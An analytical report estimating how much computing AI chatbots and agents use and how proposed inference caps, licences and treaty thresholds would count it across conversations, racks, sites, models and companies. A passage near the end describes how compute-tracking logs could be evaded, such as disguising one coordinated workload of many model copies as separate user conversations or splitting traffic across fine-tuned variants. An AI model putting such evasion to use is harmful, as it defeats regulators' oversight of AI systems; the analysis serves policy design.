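Prices give some evidence of how much of their chips' capacity actual services use. In 2025, Epoch AI looked at what companies charged to run Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta that uses all 405 billion parameters for every token. Anyone can offer the model, so competition should keep prices close to costs. An H100 rented for about $2 an hour and, at its full 8-bit speed, would have produced a million tokens for 22 cents. Companies charged $3.50 on average. If they made no profit, their chips ran at about 6% of the 8-bit peak, or 13% of the 16-bit peak. If they made a profit, these percentages would be higher,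 because less of the price would have gone on hardware.

Epoch AI settled on 10% as a rough figure for serving. The price evidence is better than benchmarks in one respect, because customers' payments also have to cover the hours when chips are idle. But Llama 3.1 405B is an unusual model by current standards, and a service with a billion users can fill its batches more easily than a small company renting out a single model.

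### Busy hours, reserves and other customers

A service needs enough chips to handle its busiest hour. Anthropic has reduced quotas at peak times and encouraged customers to use its models at quieter times, so daily peaks evidently strain its capacity. Any estimate of how much extra capacity they require is a guess. If traffic in the busiest hour is twice the average and the company keeps 20% more capacity than that hour requires, it needs 2.4 times as many chips as it would for average traffic.

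Researchers can use some of the chips that would otherwise sit idle at night. Forlini reports that Anthropic told investors it had spent years building software that assigns work to different kinds of chips across its cloud suppliers. A company that can move work around more freely needs less extra capacity for its daily peaks.

Companies also order capacity long before they know the demand. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026), in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, compare Anthropic with an airline that leases its aircraft in advance and pays whether or not the seats are full. Anthropic typically signs contracts 12 to 18 months ahead. Ordering this early could leave a company with a lot of unused hardware, but Anthropic seems to have been short of capacity in 2026. Its third-quarter costs included $5 billion for short-term computing at prices well above those in its long-term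 contracts, which a company with plenty of idle chips would have little reason to pay. Its stock market filing omits token volumes and the share of contracted capacity in use, so outsiders can't calculate the idle share directly.

Business customers account for a large part of OpenAI's serving. ChatGPT messages make up between a quarter and two thirds of combined ChatGPT and API traffic, depending on how cached tokens are counted, and half is a reasonable assumption.

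### What the energy figures imply

Electricity use offers another way to estimate how many chips ChatGPT needs. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in June 2025 that an average query uses about 0.34 watt-hours. At 2.6 billion messages a day, that comes to

0.34 watt-hours x 2.6 x 10^9 / 24 hours = 37 megawatts

Epoch AI assumes that an H100, with its share of the servers and cooling, draws up to 1,500 watts and averages about 70% of that when serving users. 37 megawatts would run 37,000 H100s at roughly 1,000 watts each, with a combined 16-bit peak of 3.7 x 10^19 FLOP/s. Writing 500-token answers at 3 x 10^18 FLOP/s would use 8% of that peak, which is close to Epoch AI's rough figure of 10%.

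The fit is weaker evidence than it looks, because the energy per query depends on the number of operations divided by the chips' utilisation. Computing at the larger estimate of 1.1 x 10^19 FLOP/s would use the same electricity if the chips ran at 29% of their peak speed, which is high for a chatbot on H100s. GB200s do more computing per watt, so they would need to run at about 20%. If Altman's figure covers everything an average message requires, ChatGPT's realised rate in mid-2025 was probably nearer 4 or 5 x 10^18 than 1.1 x 10^19. Epoch AI's estimate of 0.3 watt-hours can't show which rate is right, because it assumes both 10^14 FLOP per answer and 10% utilisation.

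Altman didn't explain how OpenAI calculated the number, so it may or may not include cooling, idle machines, image generation and long reasoning. Google gave more explanation when it published a figure of 0.24 watt-hours in August 2025. That figure includes cooling and machines kept in reserve, but leaves out training, images and video. It is the median for text prompts in the Gemini app, so a minority of prompts that need long reasoning would hardly affect it, even if they doubled the average.

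If the Gemini app now handles about 2.6 billion messages a day and each uses 0.24 watt-hours, it would draw an average of 26 megawatts. Epoch AI estimates that Google's own chips provide about 1,000 H100-equivalents per megawatt of peak power. If average draw is again 70% of peak power, the app would need about 37,000 H100-equivalents, and the middle estimate of its realised rate would again be about 30% of the chips' peak rate. The average prompt probably uses more energy than the median one, which would mean more chips and lower utilisation.

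Neither energy figure comes close to accounting for a whole fleet's power use. OpenAI had roughly 1 gigawatt of capacity in mid-2025. If half of it served users and drew 70% of its peak power, serving them took about 370 megawatts, ten times what Altman's figure implies for ChatGPT's messages.

OpenAI's spending leads to a similar result. A query that uses 0.34 watt-hours takes about 1.2 seconds on an H100, or 0.07 cents of computing at $2 an hour. At 2.6 billion queries a day, that would come to about $650 million a year, but OpenAI paid Microsoft $6 billion for serving in 2025. If the API accounted for half of that bill, ChatGPT's share would still be about five times the estimated cost of its messages. Capacity reserved for peak hours might explain a factor of two. The rest probably went to images, video, agents and long reasoning, or else Altman's figure of 0.34 watt-hours is too low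 for an average message.

### The ratio of capacity to work done

The ratio depends heavily on which services count towards the realised rate. The table compares the 16-bit capacity of two developers with different amounts of work. The 2026 estimate for OpenAI is the geometric mean of its capacity at the end of 2025 and the forecast for the end of 2026. The 2026 estimate for Google DeepMind assumes that its computing grew at the same rate as the world's.

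| Comparison | Installed capacity (FLOP/s) | Realised rate (FLOP/s) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and ChatGPT's 500-token answers, mid-2025 | 8.2 x 10^20 | 3 x 10^18 | 270 |
| OpenAI and ChatGPT's messages (middle estimate), mid-2025 | 8.2 x 10^20 | 1.1 x 10^19 | 75 |
| OpenAI and ChatGPT plus the API, mid-2026 | 3.2 x 10^21 | 6.8 x 10^19 | 47 |
| Google DeepMind and all of Google's tokens, May 2026, 30 billion active parameters | 2.5 x 10^21 | 7 x 10^19 | 35 |
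| The same, 100 billion active parameters | 2.5 x 10^21 | 2.4 x 10^20 | 10 |

Google's capacity also makes the high estimate of its realised rate unlikely. Epoch AI's rough evidence suggests that DeepMind used around 1 million of its 1.6 million H100-equivalents for research at the end of 2025. The remaining 600,000 would have grown to about 900,000 by May 2026, with a 16-bit peak of 9 x 10^20 FLOP/s. If Google's average model had 300 billion active parameters, serving it would take 7 x 10^20 FLOP/s, which would keep these chips at three quarters of their peak continuously. With the reference model, they would run at about a quarter of their peak, which is high but possible for a company whose models mostly process web pages as input. At 10% of their peak, they would perform 9 x 10^19 FLOP/s, enough for an average model of just under 40 billion active parameters if no tokens came from a cache.

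For all of a large developer's services together, the evidence supports a ratio of installed capacity to work done for users between 10 and 100, with a middle value of about 40. The upper end would apply to OpenAI if its average model were half the size of the reference model. Counting only the chips that serve users roughly halves the range, to between 5 and 50, with a middle value of 20. This means that serving chips probably average about 5% of their 16-bit peak, including quiet hours and reserves. Measuring capacity in 8-bit arithmetic doubles all of these ratios, and measuring it in 4-bit quadruples them for chips such as the GB200.

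## What do the proposals say should be counted together?

Aguirre's cap of 10^20 FLOP/s most likely applies to the computing behind one series of AI outputs, such as a single conversation. On that reading, a typical chatbot answer uses about one ten-millionth of the permitted speed. But Aguirre also suggests using the total speed of the cluster that runs the model as an approximation, and a large shared cluster can exceed the cap even when every conversation on it stays far below. ControlAI counts computing by data centre or cloud provider, and MIRI's draft treaty counts it by group of chips. None of the existing legal thresholds that *Beyond Training* (2026) reviews applies to inference, so they don't settle what should be counted together.

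### The wording of Aguirre's cap

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) words the limit in several ways. He first describes a limit on the inference that "an AI system (of connected neural networks and other software)" can perform. In his list of provisions, the limit applies to "the compute rate of AI model outputs". In the appendix on risk tiers, it applies to "any model" above 10^20 FLOP/s.

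These phrases can lead to different totals. A chatbot company runs many copies of the same model, and each copy answers different people. Copies that never exchange data are hardly "connected", so each might count as a separate system. But the software that assigns requests to the copies connects them in a sense, so the whole service might count as one system. "Any model" could mean all the copies together, since they have the same weights. "Outputs" could mean the answers given to one user or to all users.

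Appendix A of *Keep the Future Human* gives more exact definitions, which Aguirre offers as an example of how to count. He wants a standards organisation, such as NIST in the United States, to write the actual standard.

### Tracing the computing behind an output

The calculation starts from a single output, such as one answer. A regulator would identify every computation where a different result could have changed the answer. Aguirre calls this set the compute causal graph. It includes running the model to produce the answer, preparing the input, and training the model. If an AI system produced part of the input, the computing behind that part counts too, and the same rule applies to that system's own input.

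The tracing stops wherever a person has made a significant change to the input. If someone asks a chatbot to summarise a report and pastes the summary into another chatbot, the computing behind the summary counts towards the second chatbot's answer, unless the person has substantially rewritten the summary. Aguirre doesn't define "significant". He applies a similar principle to training, so if a developer trains several models and people choose one to keep, the discarded ones don't count. The count for a distilled model, which learns from a larger model's outputs, does include the larger model's training computation.

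All the operations in the graph add up to what Aguirre calls the Output Compute, the quantity that his 10^27 FLOP cap limits. His Inference Compute Rate is the speed at which this total grows from one output to the next:

rate = (Output Compute of the new output - Output Compute of the previous one) / time between them

The computing used to train the model and to produce earlier answers in the conversation is part of both totals, so it cancels out, leaving only the computing for the new output. If the reference model writes a 500-token answer in 10 seconds, it performs 10^14 FLOP at a rate of 10^13 FLOP/s. Treating every token as a separate output gives the same rate, because each token takes 2 x 10^11 FLOP and a fiftieth of a second.

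Reading a prompt can cause a short burst of computing. If the model reads 8,000 tokens in one second, it runs at 1.6 x 10^15 FLOP/s for that second, which is still about 1/60,000 of the cap. Aguirre doesn't specify an averaging period, but his liability exemption depends on a model's "maximal" rate, which suggests that bursts count.

A usable standard would count only the operations performed between two outputs, but the formula can also count earlier training. Suppose a chatbot searches the web in the middle of a conversation and reads a page written by another company's model. That model's training then enters the graph for the first time. If that training took 10^26 FLOP and the next answer comes 10 seconds later, the formula gives 10^25 FLOP/s, or 100,000 times the cap. Aguirre probably doesn't intend this, since he also describes the rate as the compute used to produce the next output.

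With that fix, the definition distinguishes between uses of the same hardware. Suppose 10,000 copies of the reference model each write 50 tokens a second. If they serve 10,000 unrelated users, each conversation runs at 10^13 FLOP/s. If they all work on one project and read each other's results with no person in between, the project runs at 10^17 FLOP/s, not counting the computation used for reading. Ten million copies would have to work together to reach the cap.

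### The cluster as an approximation

Tracing every computation would be laborious, so Aguirre approximates. For a single network running at a steady rate, he takes the Inference Compute Rate to be roughly the total speed of the cluster doing the inference. He likewise uses installed capacity instead of the rate actually achieved when he equates the reporting threshold with about 1,000 H100s.

The approximation is reasonable when a whole cluster works on one problem, but far too high for a shared service. The 500-token answer might come from a GB200 rack, whose 4-bit peak of 7.2 x 10^17 FLOP/s is 72,000 times the rate of computing used for the answer. If the rack runs at a tenth of its peak, it can write about 7,200 such answers at once, ignoring the work of processing prompts. In that case, the 72,000-fold gap consists of a factor of 7,200 from sharing and a factor of ten from unused capacity.

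A cluster of 1,000 such racks is rated at 7.2 x 10^20 FLOP/s, seven times the cap. Counting the whole cluster gives a figure 72 million times the rate that Aguirre's definition gives, although the user gets the same answer, no faster than before.

It is also unclear where the cluster ends. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) estimates that "a handful of racks" is enough to serve a trillion-parameter model, with eight copies of the model and 64 requests in a batch. Five racks have a combined peak of 3.6 x 10^18 FLOP/s, well under the cap. But the racks in a data centre usually share a fast network, and Aguirre's verification rule covers any "high-speed-interconnected cluster" above 10^18 FLOP/s. By that description, all 1,000 racks could be one cluster, and the same approximation would then put the same answer above the cap.

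### Answers computed in one batch

Even the exact definition leaves some doubt about shared hardware. If one computation comes before another and could physically affect it, Aguirre wants regulators to presume that it did unless they have a clear reason to think otherwise. That presumption could link all the answers in a batch. In principle, each answer depends only on its own user's text, but chips round their results, and the software may add numbers in a different order when the batch is larger. The resulting tiny differences can occasionally make a model choose another word that was almost equally likely.

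If a regulator therefore treated a batch as a single output, the rate would be that of the whole rack. A rack performs 7.2 x 10^16 FLOP/s at a tenth of its peak and 7.2 x 10^17 at most, so one rack would still be well below the cap. A whole service would be counted together only if the presumption also linked separate racks, for example through the software that distributes requests among them.

A company could rebut the presumption by recomputing a sample of answers one at a time, without the rest of the batch. Exact matches for every result would be good evidence that other users' requests had no effect. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) puts the computing required at about 3.8 x 10^18 FLOP for 3,200 sequences of 6,000 tokens, with a model of 100 billion active parameters. One H100 at peak speed could do that in about an hour.

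### Which reading fits Aguirre's text best?

The text favours counting by output. Aguirre presents the graph as the "ground truth" and the cluster's speed as an approximation to it. He eventually wants a certified figure attached to each output, and a regulator would learn little from these if every answer from a cluster had the same figure. He also says the caps should keep AI from operating too quickly, and running a million separate conversations doesn't make any one of them faster.

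The passages about clusters mostly concern reporting, verification and enforcement. A rough measure that errs on the high side does little harm there, because the consequence is some paperwork or a closer inspection, but it makes a poor test for a ban. However, Aguirre wants the caps to be hard limits and "as unambiguous as possible", and counting chips is much less ambiguous than tracing causes. A regulator who put clarity first could defend the cluster reading.

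Neither Aguirre nor the Future of Life Institute appears to have published a clarification. A later copy of the *Keep the Future Human* website has the same wording in Appendix A.

Comparisons of the proposals can make Aguirre's cap look more like a hardware limit than it is. Koopmanschap and Barten list it in the same row as the 10^19 FLOP/s limit from *A Narrow Path*, and treat thresholds in general as applying to any combination of chips that exceeds them. That suits a study of hardware monitoring, but Aguirre defines the rate differently.

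### Data centres, groups of chips and companies

ControlAI's compute licence depends on the total computing speed of a data centre or cloud provider, however many models or users share the machines. It covers those "operating above" 10^17 FLOP/s, which could mean the speed the chips actually reach or their maximum speed. It is also unclear whether a provider with many small sites would have to add them up. Neither question matters for a large chatbot service, since a single rack of GB200s could exceed the threshold.

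OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips, so the compute licence would apply mainly to their suppliers. Other parts of ControlAI's plan would affect the chatbots more directly. A developer building a product on a licensed model would need an application licence, which the regulator would grant automatically unless the product made the model significantly more capable. This licence wouldn't depend on computing speed or the number of users.

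The draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, has the most detailed definition of a group of chips. Chips belong together if any of these conditions holds:

- they are in the same place
- the connections between their servers add up to more than 25 gigabits per second
- they are networked to perform workloads together

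A group of chips needs monitoring if its computing capacity or memory exceeds that of 16 H100s. The drafters give the examples of a single GB200 rack and three servers with eight H100s each in the same building. They multiply a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers it works on, so an operator can't change the count by switching from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic.

This unit suits a treaty about training. At 8-bit precision and half their peak speed, 16 H100s would need about two years to perform 10^24 FLOP, the amount above which the treaty bans training. The treaty lets existing services such as ChatGPT continue, and monitoring only has to confirm that their chips aren't training new models. Scher and colleagues add that inference would need its own controls if someone had already trained a model that could cause a catastrophe just by running. They exempt existing services because the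 models of August 2025 didn't seem to them capable enough to substantially speed up the creation of superintelligence.

A regulator could also count all of one company's computing together. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, studies how limits on computing would affect AI research and describes two such rules. One limits the combined speed of the AI chips that an organisation may own and use. The other gives each organisation a budget of operations for a fixed period, such as 10^21 FLOP a month, which averages 3.8 x 10^14 FLOP/s, less than half the peak speed of one H100. Idle chips don't count against a monthly budget, because it limits only the operations actually performed. A budget equivalent to 10^20 FLOP/s would be about 2.6 x 10^26 FLOP a month.

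To see how much these rules differ, suppose a company has three data centres with 1,000 GB200 racks each. The racks all serve the same model and run at a tenth of their 4-bit peak.

| What the rule adds together | Basis | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| The computing for one conversation | Aguirre's definition | 10^13 |
| All answers from one rack | The same definition, if answers in a batch count as dependent | 7.2 x 10^16 |
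| All answers from one data centre | "AI system", if each data centre is a separate system | 7.2 x 10^19 |
| All answers from the model | "AI system" or "any model", read broadly | 2.2 x 10^20 |
| Capacity of one data centre, in 16-bit terms | Scher and colleagues | 1.8 x 10^20 |
| Capacity of one data centre, in 4-bit | Aguirre's approximation; ControlAI's licence for data centres | 7.2 x 10^20 |
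| Capacity of all the company's chips, in 4-bit | Barnett's hardware cap; ControlAI's licence for cloud providers | 2.2 x 10^21 |

The figures differ by a factor of more than 200 million. Even among the rules that count only the work done for users, the result depends on whether the data centres legally count as one system or three separate ones. As one system, they exceed Aguirre's cap by a factor of two, and as three they comply with it.

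### What each way of counting can catch

Counting by output matches Aguirre's purpose best, because it limits how much computing can go into one line of work, regardless of how many people use a service. But it requires a record of which computations fed into which others. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025) describes a proposal in which each chip would attach a "receipt" to every intermediate result, stating how much computing went into it, and pass the receipt to the next chip. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) estimates that a log covering a million separate sources would take only about 30 megabytes.

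Such a log is reliable only if it correctly records where data came from. The same paper warns that a company could hide the results of one workload in data that seems to come from outside. With a chatbot, the obvious way to do this is to present the results as users' messages. Ten million copies of a model could work on one project while appearing to hold ten million conversations, if each copy received the others' results as messages from fictitious people. Because of the human cut-off in Aguirre's definition, the copies would then not be counted together, even though they are doing the kind of computing he wants to limit. Logging a digital fingerprint of all incoming data, as the paper suggests, would give inspectors a record to check.

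Counting by cluster needs much less information. Inspectors can count chips and cables, and the chips can block connections to any chip that isn't on an approved list. Counting this way is therefore good for deciding whom to inspect. But a per-cluster cap on running systems also applies to ordinary chatbots and can miss a system spread over several clusters. Al Ramiah and colleagues see a similar weakness in limits on individual chips, since a developer can split a large training run into parts that each stay within the limit.

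Inference is easier to split across separate servers than training, because copies of a model can cooperate by exchanging text. At Aguirre's cap, the reference model would generate 500 million tokens a second. At about four bytes per token, that is 16 gigabits per second, less than the 25 gigabits per second at which the draft treaty treats separate servers as one group. A limit on fast connections alone would therefore not stop the servers in a system of that size from sharing all the text they generated. The treaty's clause about chips that perform workloads together would cover such a system, but inspectors would have to find out what the chips were working on.

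## Which services exceed the limits under each way of counting?

Each large American developer's chips exceed Aguirre's cap of 10^20 FLOP/s several times over. No single conversation comes near it, and ChatGPT's messages probably stay below it in total. Google's AI products together could be above or below the cap, since in May 2026 they required between 7 x 10^19 and 7 x 10^20 FLOP/s, depending on the size of Google's models and assuming that none of the tokens came from a cache.

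The comparisons below apply four limits to every unit: ControlAI's licence threshold (10^17), Aguirre's reporting threshold (10^18), the limit in *A Narrow Path* (10^19) and Aguirre's cap (10^20). Each proposal, however, applies its own figure to only one or two units.

### One conversation

At 50 tokens a second, the reference model runs at 10^13 FLOP/s, which is a ten-thousandth of the lowest limit and a ten-millionth of the highest. Epoch AI's spot checks found similar speeds in real chatbots, with 30 to 35 tokens a second for GPT-5.5, 40 to 45 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 50 to 60 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Pichai described a version of Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash as 12 times faster than other frontier models. That would be roughly 600 tokens a second, or 1.2 x 10^14 FLOP/s if the model were as large as the reference model.

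Attention raises the computing rate in a long conversation. If the reference model had attention like Kimi K2.6's, it would need about 10^12 FLOP per token after 128,000 tokens, instead of 2 x 10^11. At 50 tokens a second, that is 5 x 10^13 FLOP/s.

Reading a prompt causes a much larger burst of computation. If the model reads 128,000 tokens in one second, it runs at about 4 x 10^16 FLOP/s, including attention. A model with 300 billion active parameters and twice as much attention computation would reach 1.1 x 10^17 FLOP/s, just over the lowest limit.

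Whether the burst exceeds 10^17 FLOP/s also depends on how long it lasts and the period over which its speed is averaged. An otherwise idle GB200 rack, running at the 65% efficiency that Epoch AI found in benchmarks, could read the prompt in about an eighth of a second, at 3.4 x 10^17 FLOP/s. Averaged over a minute, the same work comes to 7 x 10^14 FLOP/s. The burst can't reach 10^18 FLOP/s unless several racks share the prompt. Even a prompt of a million tokens, the most that Opus 4.7 accepts, would keep one rack running at about 2.5 x 10^17 FLOP/s for five seconds.

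### One person with many agents

Some of Apple's software engineers may reportedly spend up to $300 a day on tokens. Epoch AI calculates that this buys about 5 million output tokens from Claude Opus 4.7, assuming 25 input tokens for each output token and that 80% of the input comes from a cache. The model would then process about 30 million new tokens a day. For the reference model, that averages 7 x 10^13 FLOP/s, as much as seven nonstop chatbot conversations.

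Anthropic's search for new enzymes, announced in September 2026, used far more agents. Constantin (2026), in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*, reports that the company gave its Claude Mythos 5 model a single brief, to find new systems built around reverse transcriptases (enzymes that copy RNA into DNA) in a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters. The agents worked for 21.5 hours without human input, in 949 sessions that used 215.6 million tokens. If all 949 had written continuously at 50 tokens a second, the reference model would have needed about 10^16 FLOP/s. The actual average was much lower:

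215.6 x 10^6 tokens / 77,400 seconds = about 2,800 tokens per second

This takes 6 x 10^14 FLOP/s, the same as 56 agents writing without a break. Many of the sessions probably ran one after another or spent time waiting for other software. The whole search took about 4 x 10^19 FLOP, which a system running at Aguirre's cap could perform in less than half a second.

Mythos 5 is probably larger than the reference model. If it has 900 billion active parameters, a size Nesov considered possible for Anthropic's Fable 5, the average would be 5 x 10^15 FLOP/s. Even 949 agents writing continuously would need 8.5 x 10^16 FLOP/s, which is below the lowest limit.

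Aguirre's definition would probably count much of this search together. One agent carried out each task, a second reviewed it, and agents opened new tasks as they went, so no human contribution separated one step from the next. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) describes "only high-level direction from our scientists". But the definition starts from a particular output, and the agents filed 19 reports for people to review. The discovery came from a side path, where an agent noticed a repeating pattern in raw DNA. Many of the other sessions may have had no effect on the report of that discovery, and a strict count for that report would then leave them out.

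Agents can also run other programs that need far more computing than generating the agents' own text. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*, Anthropic gave its models up to 12,500 H100-hours over a 48-hour session to design small proteins that attach to a chosen target. Claude used the chips to run existing open-source design and folding models. The allowance averages 260 H100s, which have a combined peak speed of 2.6 x 10^17 FLOP/s.

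Aguirre's phrase "connected neural networks and other software" would include those programs. The chips' capacity is above 10^17 FLOP/s, but the computing they did exceeded that rate only if Claude used the full allowance and the chips averaged more than 38% of their peak. Both figures are far below Aguirre's cap, and no company has reported running a group of agents large enough to reach it.

### One rack

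A GB200 rack's capacity is above 10^17 FLOP/s in every number format, but the work it does could be above or below that level. It performs 7 x 10^16 FLOP/s at a tenth of its 4-bit peak, and about 2.3 x 10^17 with a full load of requests to Kimi K2.6. A data centre with a single rack might therefore not need ControlAI's licence if the regulator counted work instead of capacity.

Capacity is above 10^18 only for the newer GB300 rack in 4-bit arithmetic. The work done for users stays below 10^18 on either rack.

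### One site

A data centre with 10,000 H100s needs about 10 megawatts and has a capacity of 10^19 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts. Including these, 10,000 to 30,000 draw more than 0.1 megawatts, enough for 100 H100s, or 10^17 FLOP/s. Most of these data centres hold ordinary servers instead of AI chips, but they have enough electricity to run AI chips that would exceed the limits.

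All the large AI sites Epoch AI has measured, from Colossus 2 down to Huawei's site at Horinger, have more than 10^19 FLOP/s of capacity and would exceed the limit in *A Narrow Path* if it applies to data centres. Colossus 2 also has about 15 times the capacity that Aguirre's cap allows. Horinger could be above or below that cap, because its number of chips is uncertain.

The work that a site does for users is harder to determine, because outsiders don't know how many of its chips serve users. If all of Colossus 2's chips served users and averaged 5% of their 16-bit peak, the site would perform 7 x 10^19 FLOP/s. It would reach the cap if they averaged 6.8%. The evidence on chips that serve users is consistent with averages from 2% to 20%.

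A site can also contain several companies' services. At Colossus 2, the chips Google rents have 2.8 times the capacity the cap allows. Conversely, one job can use several sites. Pichai said in May 2026 that Google could spread a training run over more than a million of its TPU chips around the world.

### All copies of one model

Gemini 4 Neon's API traffic takes about 1.4 x 10^19 FLOP/s at the reference size, with low and high cases of 4 x 10^18 and 4 x 10^19. All three figures are between 10^18 and 10^20, but whether the traffic exceeds 10^19 depends on the model's size. Google would have to report Neon's computing under Aguirre's plan if all the copies count as one model, but ordinary chats would be far below the reporting threshold if each conversation counts separately.

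The combined capacity of the chips needed for this traffic probably exceeds the cap. It would be 2.9 x 10^20 FLOP/s if the chips ran at 5% of their 16-bit peak, but it could be as low as 2 x 10^19 FLOP/s with a small model and chips that are kept busy.

A company could reduce the computing speed counted for each model by offering several slightly different versions. If Google divided Neon's traffic equally among ten fine-tuned variants, and the regulator treated them as ten models, each would run at 1.4 x 10^18 FLOP/s.

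### One consumer product

ChatGPT's messages take about 1.8 x 10^19 FLOP/s in the middle case. With today's estimated 51,000 messages a second, the result depends on the size of the average model and on how many new tokens it processes for each message:

- With 30 billion active parameters, ChatGPT reaches 10^19 FLOP/s at 3,300 new tokens per message and 10^20 at 33,000.
- With 100 billion, it reaches them at 980 and 9,800.
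- With 300 billion, it reaches them at 330 and 3,300.

At the middle estimate of 1,800 new tokens per message, ChatGPT is probably between 10^19 and 10^20, but frequent web searches or long reasoning with a large model could take it over the cap. Even with 500 tokens per message and 30 billion active parameters, it is at 1.5 x 10^18, which is above 10^18.

The capacity that OpenAI sets aside for ChatGPT is probably above the cap, though the evidence conflicts. Altman's figure of 0.34 watt-hours per query, applied to 4.4 billion messages a day, implies about 62,000 H100s, or 6 x 10^19 FLOP/s. The middle estimate of the realised rate implies a capacity of 3.7 x 10^20 FLOP/s if the chips run at 5% of peak. If 35 to 50% of OpenAI's whole fleet in mid-2026 served users, and ChatGPT took between a quarter and two thirds of that, ChatGPT's share would be 3 x 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP/s. Altman's figure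 may exclude reserve capacity and long reasoning, so the higher estimates seem more likely.

The estimate for the Gemini app's text is even less certain. It is below 10^18 in the low case and above 10^20 in the high case. Google's energy figure implies about 37,000 H100-equivalents, but if the app receives a quarter as many messages as assumed, even its capacity could be slightly below 10^19.

### One company

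Google is the clearest example of a company that could meet a cap on work done but exceed the same cap on capacity. In May 2026, the computing its services performed was within Aguirre's cap if its average model had fewer than 41 billion active parameters, or if a cache supplied enough of the tokens. The chips that Google DeepMind used that month could perform about 2.5 x 10^21 FLOP/s, 25 times the cap, regardless of model size.

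Counting each product separately could bring Google below the cap again. Pichai said the company had 13 products with over a billion users each. Google processed about 870 million tokens a second outside the API, and a single product would have to process 57% of them to reach 10^20 FLOP/s with the reference model. Search might account for that share, but it probably uses smaller models.

At the October rate that Rijo reports, Google's API alone would slightly exceed the cap if it ran the reference model. But this traffic comes from many unrelated customers. Pichai said top companies each use about 1 trillion tokens a day, and a customer of that size would need only 2.3 x 10^18 FLOP/s.

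OpenAI's total is less certain because the ChatGPT estimate depends on message length. ChatGPT and the API together use about 6.8 x 10^19 FLOP/s with the reference model, and would reach the cap if the models averaged 147 billion active parameters. They would fall below 10^19 only under unlikely assumptions, such as models averaging 30 billion active parameters and a cache supplying 80% of the API's tokens. The fleet's 1.7 x 10^21 FLOP/s at the end of 2025 exceeded every limit.

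A budget for all of a company's computing, of the kind Barnett describes, would also count research and training, which used at least half of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025. If the chips used for this work averaged 30% of their 16-bit peak, they performed 2.6 x 10^20 FLOP/s. They would have had to average less than 12% to stay under 10^20 FLOP/s, so OpenAI's research and training alone probably exceeded such a budget.

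### How small a service has to be

An average ChatGPT user sends 3.7 messages a day. At 1,800 new tokens per message, serving that user with the reference model takes about 1.5 x 10^10 FLOP/s, averaged over the day. A chatbot with the same usage per user would pass 10^17 FLOP/s with 6.5 million weekly users, 10^18 with 65 million and 10^19 with 650 million. It would need 6.5 billion to reach Aguirre's cap.

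Many businesses that build on AI models are below all four limits. Pichai reported that over 375 Google Cloud customers had each processed more than 1 trillion tokens in a year. A service that processes 1 trillion tokens a year averages 32,000 tokens a second, which takes 6 x 10^15 FLOP/s, a sixteenth of the lowest limit. A chatbot with about 400,000 weekly users would process the same number of tokens.

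The hardware for such a service could still exceed 10^17. The service would need 63 H100s if they averaged 10% of their peak, or 127 at 5%. If the company rented a whole GB200 rack for convenience, the rack would exceed 10^17 in any number format.

SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five large American developers, had enough chips at the end of 2025 to perform 6 x 10^20 FLOP/s, which is six times Aguirre's cap if the cap applies to capacity. If its ratio of capacity to computing done for users was between 10 and 100, like OpenAI's and Google's, it performed 6 x 10^18 to 6 x 10^19 FLOP/s for users, which is below the cap. The figure may have been even lower, since Grok probably had fewer users per chip than OpenAI's and Google's services.

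### The full comparison

In the table, "work" is the rate of computing actually used to serve users, and "capacity" is the peak speed of the chips. A result is undetermined if some plausible assumptions put it above the limit and others put it below. Capacity is measured in 16-bit arithmetic unless the last column mentions another format.

| Unit | FLOP/s | 10^17 | 10^18 | 10^19 | 10^20 | Reason for undetermined results |
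|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One conversation, writing: work | 10^13 | Below | Below | Below | Below | – |
| One conversation, reading 128,000 tokens: work | 4 x 10^16 over one second | Undetermined | Below | Below | Below | Model size; averaging period |
| Enzyme search, 949 agent sessions: work | 6 x 10^14 on average; at most about 10^16 | Below | Below | Below | Below | – |
| Protein design with its tools: work | Up to 2.6 x 10^17 | Undetermined | Below | Below | Below | Use of the chips |
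| Protein design with its tools: capacity | 2.6 x 10^17 | Above | Below | Below | Below | – |
| One rack: work | 7 x 10^16 to 2.3 x 10^17 | Undetermined | Below | Below | Below | Utilisation |
| One rack: capacity | 1.8 x 10^17 to 1.1 x 10^18 | Above | Undetermined | Below | Below | Number format; GB200 or GB300 |
| Colossus 2, if it only served users: work | 3 x 10^19 to 3 x 10^20 | Above | Above | Above | Undetermined | Utilisation |
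| Colossus 2: capacity | 1.5 x 10^21 | Above | Above | Above | Above | – |
| Horinger: capacity | 8 x 10^19 | Above | Above | Above | Undetermined | Number format; number of chips |
| Gemini 4 Neon, API: work | 1.4 x 10^19 | Above | Above | Undetermined | Below | Model size |
| Gemini 4 Neon, API: capacity | 2 x 10^19 to 2 x 10^21 | Above | Above | Above | Undetermined | Model size; utilisation |
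| ChatGPT messages: work | 1.5 x 10^18 to 4 x 10^20 | Above | Above | Undetermined | Undetermined | Tokens per message; model size |
| ChatGPT messages: capacity | 6 x 10^19 to 10^21 | Above | Above | Above | Undetermined | Conflicting energy and fleet estimates |
| Gemini app, text: work | 5 x 10^17 to 2.5 x 10^20 | Above | Undetermined | Undetermined | Undetermined | Number of messages; tokens per message; model size |
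| Gemini app, text: capacity | 10^19 to several times 10^20 | Above | Above | Undetermined | Undetermined | Number of messages; utilisation |
| OpenAI, ChatGPT and API: work | 5 x 10^18 to 5 x 10^20 | Above | Above | Undetermined | Undetermined | Model size; cached tokens; tokens per message |
| OpenAI, whole fleet: capacity | 1.7 x 10^21 | Above | Above | Above | Above | – |
| Google, all tokens, May 2026: work | 1.5 x 10^19 to 7 x 10^20 | Above | Above | Above | Undetermined | Model size; cached tokens |
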